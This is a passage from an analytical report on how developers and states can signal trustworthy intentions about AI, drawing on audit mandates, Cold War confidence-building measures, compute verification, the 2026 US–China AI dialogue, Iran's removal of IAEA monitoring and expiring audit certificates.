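Critics of mandates worry about box-ticking. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but largely leaves the developer to decide which risks are acceptable, so a company could write a lax framework and still comply fully. The chemical industry's audits had the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would address this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and having verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safeguards work. That seems a good answer in principle, but it depends on having enough qualified verifiers who are independent of the industry. The bill would have Congress's auditors report on this every year.

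People may also trust an inspected developer too much. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) recall that in their earlier models, safe AI and effective regulation required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. Regulators in these models pay for thorough checks and gain when people adopt AI. If users trust every regulated product, a regulator can save money by checking carelessly and still benefit from adoption. The paper therefore adds journalists and other commentators who can investigate regulators or developers, but they too may prefer to avoid the effort. Regulators could reduce false reassurance by publishing what their inspectors examined and how often they find faults planted as a test.

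The remaining objection is that a mandate destroys the information in a voluntary choice, but very little would be lost, because developers mostly volunteer for scrutiny that an ill-intentioned developer could also accept, such as government testing. The loss would be serious if more of them volunteered for demanding inspections, since agreeing to one can be strong evidence before anyone has looked at any records. Making the current tests compulsory would also add little, since a clean test of a single model is weak evidence of its maker's aims. A law would help much more if it opened company-wide records to inspectors, which few developers have offered to do voluntarily.

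## Confidence-building measures between states

States that want to reassure each other have to agree on what to disclose, because no law can make a rival state open its records. Either side can later withdraw. During the Cold War, the two blocs in Europe made military exercises and weapons tests more predictable without giving up any tanks or missiles. Researchers have since proposed similar measures for AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced one.

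### The Stockholm Document

To outsiders, a military exercise can look like preparation for an invasion, and sometimes it is. Soviet-led forces held exercises in Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 and invaded the country that August. In 1975 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which included the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. They went much further in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), which applied to the whole of Europe from January 1987.

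| Exercise | What the host state must do |
|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Notify every other member 42 days ahead |
| A landing or parachute drop by at least 3,000 troops | The same |
| More than 40,000 troops | Also list it in a calendar by 15 November of the year before |
| More than 75,000 troops | Also announce it by 15 November two years before |

A notification gives the purpose, dates and area of the exercise, and the number of troops, tanks, guns and helicopters. For larger exercises, the host must also invite up to two observers from every other member, brief them daily with maps and let them see the main combat units. But the host guides the observers and can keep restricted sites closed.

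A state that doubts another is keeping to the rules can request an inspection. It names an area, and the other state has to agree within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. A dispute about the reasons for the request cannot delay them. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, negotiators spent many hours making sure that an American team over the Soviet Union would be flown exactly where it wanted. American inspectors made the first such visit in August 1987, to an exercise near Minsk.

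No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Three short visits would rarely find a hidden army by chance, so the inspecting state needs satellites or other intelligence to know where to look. A state's allies could have used up its quota with friendly inspections, but the members promised in an annex not to use their alliances to get around the inspection system.

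These rules help because they make preparations for an attack stand out, even though an aggressive state could sign them and keep all its weapons. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, credits them with reducing the "remote but still significant" risk of a surprise attack. Suppose that one in 100 large troop concentrations is preparation for an attack. If no state announces its exercises, a neighbour that sees troops gathering can infer only a 1% risk of attack. If states announce 95% of their peaceful exercises and an attacker announces nothing, the risk from an unannounced concentration is about 17%. An attacker could announce its preparations as an exercise, but that would give its neighbours six weeks to get ready.

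The rules have weak points. A state that gives its troops no warning of an exercise has to notify other states only when the exercise begins, and has to invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm rules in 1990, kept an exemption for such snap exercises. Russia held one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as its forces were seizing Crimea. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a 2017 exercise, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Several NATO governments believed the real number was far higher.

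In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not provide one and invaded later that month. The procedure could not stop the invasion, but a state that was only holding an exercise would have had little reason to withhold an explanation.

### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory to take photographs. It eventually had 34 members. A host could redirect a flight for safety but not to protect a secret site. Any member could obtain copies of the photographs, which helped countries without spy satellites.

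The treaty limited what the flights could reveal. The cameras could not show details smaller than about 30 centimetres, so observers could tell a tank from a truck but could not study a weapon's design. The host had at least 72 hours' notice before the observers arrived, which gave it time to cover a new missile but not to move an army. It also inspected the aircraft before the flight and had its own people on board.

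The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia's breakaway regions, and had refused a flight over a large military exercise in 2019. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass photographs of its territory to the United States.

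Each country's withdrawal is weak evidence of its intentions. A state might end the flights because it is planning an attack, because it has good satellites and loses little by leaving, or because its main rival has left while that rival's allies can still fly over it. Russia's earlier restrictions on flights over particular places were more informative, since they suggested where it had something to protect.

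### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty remained unratified, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance, since the same bomb shakes the ground by different amounts in different kinds of rock. Some officials suspected that the Soviets had exceeded the limit.

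In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. Instruments recorded how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable, and scientists calculated the yield from this speed. Both sides also recorded the explosions on distant seismometers, so they could compare the two methods.

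The experiment was poor evidence that either country had kept to the limit, because the host could choose a bomb that was under it. But it gave both countries a measuring method they had seen work. They agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

### Declarations that nobody checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations and expanded them in 1991. States are supposed to report their high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and any past weapons programmes.

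Participation has been poor. In the late 2010s roughly 80 of about 180 members sent a declaration each year, and in the early 2020s a little over half did. Some governments also keep their declarations from the public. No inspectorate checks whether the declarations are accurate or complete, and the Soviet Union took part while hiding its weapons programme.

A missing declaration usually means that a small ministry lacks the staff to fill in the forms, so it is weak evidence of intent. A completed one is somewhat more useful, because other governments can compare it with scientific publications, satellite images and defectors' accounts. By contrast, the Stockholm rules let a government that doubted a notification send inspectors to check it.

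### Enough transparency but not too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states usually don't agree to more monitoring, even though it can reassure them. An arms agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to detect cheating, but the same monitoring can make an attack more attractive by showing a rival where a state is weak or where to aim. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can detect cheating without making the monitored state too vulnerable.

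A simplified version shows how this can fail. Let t be the chance that monitoring catches a cheater. In the running example, cheating stops being worthwhile when t is above 0.2. Suppose monitoring also gives the inspecting state information worth 20t to it in an attack, and that attacking would otherwise leave it 8 worse off. An attack is then not worthwhile as long as t is below 0.4, so any level of monitoring between 0.2 and 0.4 works. If that information were worth 50t instead, the upper limit would fall to 0.16. Monitoring strict enough to stop cheating would then make an attack worthwhile, and both sides would do better to refuse it.

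Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. By their estimate, these three arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over two centuries. Iraq had some reason to fear the inspections, because the United States reportedly used information from them to choose targets when it bombed the country in December 1998.

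Confidence-building measures face the same difficulty as agreements that limit weapons. Open Skies restricted cameras and the Stockholm rules allowed closed sites, which reduced what a rival could learn but left large troop movements visible.

### Where AI falls

AI software seems poorly suited to monitoring. Inspectors can't carry away the tanks they count, but they could copy a model's weights, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fit on a pocket-sized drive. They might also learn which inputs confuse a military system and how to exploit them. Their findings could soon be out of date, because the host could retrain the model or change its instructions after they left.

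Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), consider how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into a country's armed forces and economy. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors have to see a great deal to learn anything. AI seems to fit both conditions well.

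Hardware is easier to monitor. A data centre with 100,000 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each needs 140 megawatts of power, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. A state that declares such a site reveals little, since its rivals have probably found it already. But satellite photographs, like published compute figures, don't show what the chips are doing.

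### Measures proposed for AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a set of confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Several concern unmanned ships and aircraft, which might misinterpret each other's actions and start a fight without human orders. Horowitz and Scharre suggest rules for autonomous vehicles similar to the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea, which banned mock attacks and set out signals for ships to use near each other. They also suggest visible markings on autonomous vehicles and areas the vehicles may not enter. For nuclear weapons, they suggest that states agree to keep humans in control of launches and not to put the weapons on unmanned platforms.

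In January 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, held a workshop on measures that AI laboratories as well as governments could take. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), cover hotlines, sharing of incident reports, system cards, watermarks that identify AI-generated material, joint red-teaming, and shared datasets and tests.

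| Measure | What it would reveal, and to whom | How the receiver could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline or incident reports | One side's account of an accident, to the other government | Compare it with traces on its own computers |
| Rules for encounters between unmanned vehicles | How the vehicles behave, to crews nearby | Watch them |
| Markings on autonomous vehicles | Which vehicles steer themselves, to anyone who sees them | Hardly at all, since the markings could be false |
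| Humans in control of nuclear launches | A stated policy, to everyone | Not without access to the launch system |
| No nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms | Which platforms carry them, to rivals | Satellites and inspections of bases, in part |
| System cards | A model's abilities and known risks, to everyone | Test the model, if it is available |
| Watermarks | Where a picture or text came from, to anyone with a detector | Run the detector, though a missing mark proves nothing |
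| Shared tests | How the other side measures danger | Run the same tests |
| Joint red-teaming | A model's faults, to everyone taking part | Take part |

Joint red-teaming of an advanced model would reveal the most to a rival, which is also the problem with weapons inspections. States might start with an older or publicly available model, so that they learn mainly about each other's methods, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988.

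These measures would do little to expose a secret training run, because each depends on what a state volunteers or on vehicles that outsiders can already see.

### Checking compute between states

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect an undeclared data centre or training run. Five need no permission from the state under suspicion: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers. The other two rely on chips that could report their location or what they have been used for.

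In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to verify declared training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of its declared runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether their fingerprints matched those records. If a secret run used 1% of a country's declared chips and left a fingerprint on each, a sample of 100 chips would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. The inspectors would not need to take the model's weights out of the country.

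Sampling covers only the chips on the list, so a state could use others. One remedy is to count chips as they leave the factory and track each one through every sale, but even small errors matter. If a country has a million advanced chips and cannot account for 3% of them, 30,000 are missing. The training run in the earlier example took 10,000 chips 90 days, and the missing chips could complete it in 30. Some chips break or get lost, so a gap of this size wouldn't prove cheating. Chips already in use when the count began would be even harder to trace.

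An inspecting state would also worry that the host had tampered with the chips to produce false reports, while the host would worry that monitoring devices could steal its secrets or let a rival shut down its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines six largely independent approaches: one based on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one failed, the others might still detect cheating. When the paper was published, many of the technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested against attack.

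### Promises and joint tests

The main international agreements on military AI are promises. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, had more than 50 supporters by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. States that endorse it say they will test military AI carefully, have senior officials oversee important uses and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and provides for no inspections. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

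In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither could check the other's compliance without studying its nuclear command system, which any state would be very reluctant to show a rival. Both also had good reasons to keep humans in control whatever their intentions toward each other. The agreement may still have helped officials in each government argue against automation.

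In November 2024, AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network, and several began to test the same models and compare results. The first exercise used a Meta model that anyone could download, so no participant had to reveal a secret. Like the Joint Verification Experiment, these tests help governments trust a method before they rely on it. But China is not a member of the network, and most members are partners that already share information.

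### The US–China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). After President Trump met Xi in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

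*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes slightly different accounts of the talks from the White House and China's State Council. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026". Neither defined what counts as an AI incident. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the communication channel for AI incidents had no starting date, and that nobody had said what information each side would send.

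Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. But both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI.

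A channel between states could provide evidence of intent by helping them tell accidents from attacks. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, and Chinese officials initially think there is an 80% chance that it was an accident. If the United States would report 60% of accidents before China noticed them, but only 5% of deliberate attacks, an early report raises that estimate to 98%. If China discovers the intrusion by itself, the estimate falls to 63%. An early report is credible mainly because it gives up the advantage of surprise. A report that arrives after the victim has complained is much weaker evidence, since an attacker would also call the intrusion an accident.

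China could also compare such a report with the records on the hospital's computers. It could not do this for an accident that stayed inside an American laboratory, so China would learn of one only if the United States or a leaker disclosed it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

### What followed by December

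On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would continue in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi again. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Sharing methods would go further than exchanging views, because each government could run the other's tests and judge whether they would detect problems.

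Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person's involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, and that the Americans had not explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

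VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but he had reason to present the trip as a success. Without an agreed text, China could later deny having promised anything about military operations, and either government could claim to be keeping its word.

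The promised dialogue is harder to trace. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming and proposed that it cover what developers must do before releasing a system. In December the *South China Morning Post* called the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the two countries should now agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

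The delay doesn't show that either government was insincere. They had tied the dialogue to trade talks, and even an honest government needs time to decide which secrets an incident report might reveal. But neither will have learned anything verifiable from the channel until one sends a report through it or the two exchange a test.

The American and Chinese armed forces have made more progress on older problems. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to reduce unsafe encounters between the two militaries, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They had not yet finished a written agreement on preventing accidents. The remark in the title, by the Pentagon's policy chief Elbridge Colby, is weak evidence of American intent, since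 a government that did want to strangle China would deny it too. A commitment to limit how close ships and aircraft may come is easier to believe, because crews on each side can see whether the other keeps it.

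## How long a signal of intent stays valid

When a developer or a state accepts scrutiny, observers learn something about its aims at that moment, but they mostly want to know what it will do later. By then it may be stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, or have different leaders, which they call the type shift problem.

### Waiting for a better moment

Strong states can punish a weaker one that misbehaves, so a rising state has reason to cooperate whatever its aims. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which worked within American-led institutions and did little to change them. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because open hostility might have led the United States to obstruct its economic growth. The United States could not tell whether China was hostile, so it hedged.

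China once followed a policy of "hide capabilities and bide time". It has since become much more open about its willingness to fight over Taiwan and the South China Sea. A state that had been waiting all along might do this, but Yoder also links the change to a slower rise in China's power and a growing belief that China's goals conflict with those of the United States.

Early hostility can be misleading too. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere. As the United States grew stronger, it got its way on those issues, and the two countries' remaining goals turned out to be largely compatible.

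An ill-intentioned sender has to decide whether waiting to defect is worthwhile. Suppose pretending to be benign reduces its payoff by 2 each period, defecting later wins it a prize of 100, and it values anything one period away at 0.8 of its value now. If the prize is ten periods away, it is worth 10.7 today and the total loss from pretending is worth 8.9, so the sender pretends. At eleven periods, the prize is worth 8.6 and the loss 9.1, so it does not. The table gives the longest wait the sender would accept under different conditions.

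| Conditions | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending costs 2 a period | 10 periods | 20 periods |
| Pretending costs 4 a period | 8 periods | 17 periods |
| Pretending costs 2, with a 20% chance of exposure each period | 6 periods | 11 periods |

In the last row, although exposure ends the plan but brings no other penalty, the risk of it still shortens the wait much more than doubling the burden of good behaviour does. Repeated scrutiny that could uncover the plan therefore protects better against a patient sender than scrutiny that is merely burdensome.

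Yoder mentions two other ways to discourage pretence between states. The receiver can oppose a rising state to a limited extent however that state behaves, which reduces what the state gains by pretending. Or the receiver can withdraw from a region and see how the rising state uses its new freedom. Withdrawing is risky, but it may reveal more, because a state shows its aims best when nobody is constraining it.

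### Why powerful AI makes waiting more attractive

If AI could give one country a decisive lead over all others, the reward for defecting would be enormous and might be only a few years away. In the case described in the first row of the table, both types would behave well in the years before such a lead, so good behaviour in that period would be almost no evidence of intent.

Penalties may also become less effective over time. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that seems huge today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with a decisive lead might no longer need their cooperation.

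This also affects deposits. If the United States placed assets with a third party and got them back on a fixed date, an aggressive US government could wait until then to act. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that never has to be returned. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target.

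They reply more generally that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive lead, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Partial reassurance can then be enough if it keeps the rival from thinking that an attack is worthwhile.

Suppose the rival would lose 10 by attacking now and 100 by falling victim to a decisive US lead. It attacks if it thinks the chance of becoming a victim is above 10%. If it is certain that the lead is coming, the United States has to convince it that the chance of aggression once the lead arrives is no more than 10%. If it sees only a 30% chance of such a lead, the United States has to convince it that the chance of aggression is no more than a third, which is much easier.

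Reassurance only has to last until a rival expects to catch up. A rival that expects to do so in five years has to believe in American restraint only for those five years.

This reply seems sound, but it depends on the rival continuing to doubt that a decisive lead will occur. If AI systems improve and the rival's estimate of the chance of such a lead rises from 30% to 80%, the rival will hold back only if it thinks the chance of aggression is at most 12.5%. The same signal may then no longer be enough, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

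### When the aims themselves change

Elections and resignations bring in new decision-makers, and people already in office can change their minds. Patell and Guest think rivals may be especially worried about this with AI, because no official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive lead would bring, and few people would trust a stranger's promise about using it.

In their formal model, a restrained state may turn aggressive before it gains its lead. Its rival holds back only if the chance of that change is no greater than the loss from attacking now divided by the loss from becoming a victim later. With the figures above, the limit is 10%. If a restrained government has a 3% chance each year of giving way to an aggressive one, the chance is 8.7% after three years and 11.5% after four. The rival would therefore tolerate a wait of three years but not four, even if it were sure the present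 government meant well.

Patell and Guest apply this result to a state that has committed itself to a promise by accepting a penalty for breaking it. But if the penalty exceeded anything an aggressive government could gain by breaking the promise, a change of aims would make no difference. The problem of changing aims is worst for signals that reveal only what the present leaders want.

An inspector can sometimes detect a plan to wait, because somebody has already made it and may have written it down, but cannot detect a plan that nobody has made yet. The only remedy is to keep checking. Patell and Guest similarly think diplomacy can provide fresh evidence that a government's aims have not changed.

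The same applies to companies. If Altman had not returned to OpenAI after its board removed him in 2023, anything outsiders had inferred from his conduct would have been of little use for predicting his successor's.

### Continuing access as an alarm

If inspectors have continuing access, a sender that wants to start misbehaving has to evict them, hide its activity from them or risk exposure. Eviction is visible, so it can warn others, but the warning is useful only if it leaves them enough time to act before the harm occurs. If a secret project takes twelve months and other states need six months to respond, evicting the inspectors at the start gives those states enough warning. The warning comes too late if the sender can hide the first eleven months of work from the inspectors and evict them only for the last month.

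Iran's reduction of nuclear monitoring shows how hard such a warning can be to interpret. In a 2015 deal with other powers, Iran accepted much more monitoring than the IAEA's ordinary safeguards required. The United States left the deal in 2018 and imposed sanctions. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law demanding sanctions relief, including full access to the proceeds of oil sales. The government had to suspend the extra inspections two months after ratification unless Iran received that relief, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*.

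On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop eight sets of "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. These measures included the Additional Protocol and the monitoring of enrichment and of workshops that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records one objection, that a rule on the list, modified Code 3.1, was a legal obligation Iran could not suspend by itself.

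There was only partial cause for alarm at first. In the IAEA's *Joint statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran and the agency agreed that ordinary safeguards would continue and that the agency could continue necessary monitoring for up to three months. Cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings under seal and, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Agrees to Extend Inspections of Nuclear Sites*, promised to hand them over once sanctions eased. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, admitted that his agency had less access than before.

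Iran kept letting inspectors service the equipment after the agreement expired. But in June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some cameras and destroyed data. The IAEA could not install replacements until December, so it could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between.

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran, after Grossi reported that Iran had not credibly explained traces of uranium at three undeclared locations. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove the monitoring equipment that went beyond ordinary safeguards, and inspectors began taking down cameras on 9 June. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* put the number of cameras to be removed at 27. About 40 others stayed in place under ordinary safeguards.

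### How to read Iran's reasons

In 2021 Iran said it was obeying its own law. In 2022 its atomic energy organisation said the cameras had been a gesture of goodwill that the IAEA had failed to appreciate and treated as a duty (IRNA, *Iran Stops IAEA’s Beyond Safeguards Cameras*, 2022). The Iranian government called the board's resolution political.

A Washington Institute analysis found that the law was not the main driver of Iran's nuclear activity, because two successive governments had sidestepped some of its key provisions and gone further than it required in other ways.

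Sanctions relief is a more plausible motive, and a government with no plan to build a bomb could have shared it. Iran's preservation of the recordings fits this motive, since Iran could trade them. A government that only wanted to hide its work would have had less reason to keep the recordings, though it could have kept them to avoid a stronger reaction and never handed them over.

Ending access is therefore evidence of ill intent, but not proof, as with the withdrawals from Open Skies. For example, an observer might be 70% confident that a state has no weapons plan. If 40% of states without a plan and 80% of states with one would end access in these circumstances, the observer's confidence would fall to 54% after the state ended access.

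The law gave other governments more than two months' notice before monitoring was cut back in 2021, but they had only about a day in 2022. The workshop cameras had recorded Iran making centrifuge parts, which it would still have had to assemble and run before it could enrich uranium in secret, so the loss of monitoring came well before the worst possible use of those parts. But the same law had ordered Iran to produce and store at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, according to NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. A larger stockpile leaves a state with less work to do before it could make a bomb, so the time to respond was shrinking as monitoring was cut back.

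Governments knew exactly when the cameras had gone, but each week without them made it harder to find out what Iran had done in the meantime. According to the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), the agency might still have been able to check Iran's account if it reinstalled its equipment within three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter inspections to check it.

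An alarm also needs someone to respond to it. Patell and Guest describe a 2015 rule meant to guarantee a response. If any party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This removed the need to organise a majority for punishment, but it also made a false alarm more harmful.

### Contracts that end by themselves

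Apollo's and Transluce's assessments at OpenAI will end after a few weeks or months. They can expose problems during that time, but the assessors' departure isn't evidence of a developer's intent, because they would leave on the agreed date whether the developer was benign or ill-intentioned.

Access that continues until somebody ends it, or a contract that companies normally renew, is more useful because observers can learn from its ending. Suppose 80% of benign developers and 30% of ill-intentioned ones would renew. An observer who was 70% confident that a developer was benign would be only 40% confident after learning that it had not renewed. Outsiders would also need to know who ended the arrangement, because an assessor might leave for lack of staff or money.

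This alarm could come early enough for a large new training run. The run in the earlier example took 90 days, so if a developer evicted its assessors on the first day, others would have three months to ask why. The alarm would be much less useful against a developer that already had a capable model and only wanted to misuse it, because the misuse might take only days.

### Findings that expire

Audit findings can also become outdated even if the developer's aims stay the same. If there is a 10% chance each week that a developer makes an important change to a system, a finding about that system has a 35% chance of still applying ten weeks later. The summary of the METR and Redwood pilot took ten weeks to appear, so it is best read as a description of the past.

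*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes to check different parts of a company at different speeds:

- Governance, security and safety culture change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year.
- A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review.
- Automated monitoring would run continuously to catch changes in a model's behaviour or settings.

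Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model's version, its safeguards and how customers access it. If one of these changed significantly, auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. Alternatively, AI certificates could expire on a set date.

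An expired certificate would make it obvious that an old report no longer applies, which observers now have to discover for themselves. The paper also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This would make it harder for a company to let its certificate lapse quietly and keep benefiting from the old result.

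The main difficulty is deciding which changes should suspend a certificate. Developers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers change most regulated products, and a model's behaviour can shift gradually. If every small update triggered a suspension, benign developers would be suspended constantly and observers would soon ignore it. A rule that counted only major updates would let a developer make a large change in many small steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold yet.

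Its example conditions also concern the system more than the people in charge. A certificate meant as evidence of intent would also need to lapse if the company changed owners or chief executives, or took on a secret military contract. Software can detect a new model version automatically, but auditors would learn of such a contract only if someone told them or they could still read the company's records.
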